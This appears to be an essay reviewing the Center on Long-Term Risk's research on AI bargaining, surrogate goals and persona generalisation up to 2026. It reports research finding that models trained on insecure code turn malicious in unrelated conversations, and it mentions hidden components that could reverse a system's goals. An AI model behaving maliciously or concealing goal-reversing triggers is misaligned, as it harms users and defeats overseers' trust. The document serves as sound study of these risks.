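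Dafoe also doubts that transparency would solve the problem. A bargainer has little reason to let a rival inspect its internal workings. Even if it did, the rival might miss a single hidden component that could reverse the system's goals under certain conditions. This is a serious objection to applying program equilibrium directly to neural networks, but it matters less when a model delegates its decision to a short program that it can't later override.

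Dafoe argues for cooperative skill but warns that cooperation can hurt those left out. He also thinks many claims of path dependence in technology are probably overstated, because costs and benefits often lead people to the same technology whatever they tried first. If this is true of AI bargaining, early choices will matter less than Clifton hoped. But Dafoe was talking about technologies that people could abandon for better ones, and an AI system's binding promise might be impossible to abandon.

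### How the Center changed course

The 2020 agenda concentrated on the theory of bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk updated its plans for multi-agent research in March 2021, and in June 2024 it published Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a plan for experiments. Taylor proposed measuring traits that could make AI systems more likely to start or escalate a conflict, such as spite, vengefulness and a taste for risk, and finding out which kinds of training produce them. One project trained models to behave spitefully in simple games and then checked whether they became spiteful in other situations.

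Taylor was unsure whether results from 2024 models would apply to transformative AI. She expected more value from the skills the researchers would gain, and thought they would probably change direction within a few years.

In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to put most of its research effort into experiments on language models and listed three possible topics: how models develop different personas, how they behave in long interactions with each other, and how AI could help with strategy research. It chose personas, according to its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor left in August.

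The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent work on personas has reached a much wider audience than its work on bargaining. Its researchers helped discover that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. A paper on this in *Nature*, listed on the Center's *Research* page, reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. The Center also led work on a training method that limits this effect, and Anthropic later found that the method helped with its own models. The Center could hardly have planned this research in the 2020 agenda, since the work concerns how language models generalise from their training.

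The Center kept bargaining theory as its other main programme, now focused on safe Pareto improvements. In 2020 Clifton called surrogate goals "little-discussed" and covered them in part of one section. By summer 2026 the Center had published a new agenda on the subject, held a workshop on what AI companies could do, and planned an online course to find more researchers. But it said its "very limited capacity" was holding the work back. Of its eight summer fellows, six worked on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements.

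These changes support part of the original bet. The Center found the most general questions, about promises and threats, useful enough to keep working on after the form of AI became clearer. But its experiments changed with the technology, and the most widely used results came from studying models that did not exist in 2020. Staff changes and funders' interests probably also affected which work continued, so the Center's choices are an imperfect measure of what was worth studying.

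### What carried over

| Line of work | Carried over to language models | Needed rebuilding | Not used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program equilibrium | Players can cooperate by reading each other's commitments | Models write short programs because others can't read their weights | Binding deals between commercial agents |
| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | The definitions and the theory | A new goal became a procedure for detecting and translating threats | Protection against real threats |
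| Learning-aware methods | Agents can influence how others learn | A new algorithm uses written histories | Routine training of commercial models |
| Test suites | Agents should face unfamiliar partners | Text-based games replaced visual worlds | Decisions about whether to release a model |

The last column covers only public information, so companies may have done more in private. The Center is still writing proposals for AI companies and has not announced that any company has adopted one.

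Surrogate goals also show how slowly this work can move. Baumann proposed them in 2017, the general theory appeared in 2022, and the first published experiment on language models came in 2026. This partly supports Ord's point that certain projects have stages people must complete in order, since nobody could have run the experiment before capable language models existed. But a larger field would probably have tested newer models and published sooner.

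Nobody can observe what would have happened if this research had started later. Tennenholtz's basic program can be described in one sentence, and someone would probably have thought of it soon after language models could write code. Safe Pareto improvements are less obvious. Researchers who started in 2024 might have spent years looking for them, or might have had an AI system work out the theory in a week, now that such systems can solve famous problems in mathematics. But someone would still have had to ask the question, and few people outside this small field were asking it.
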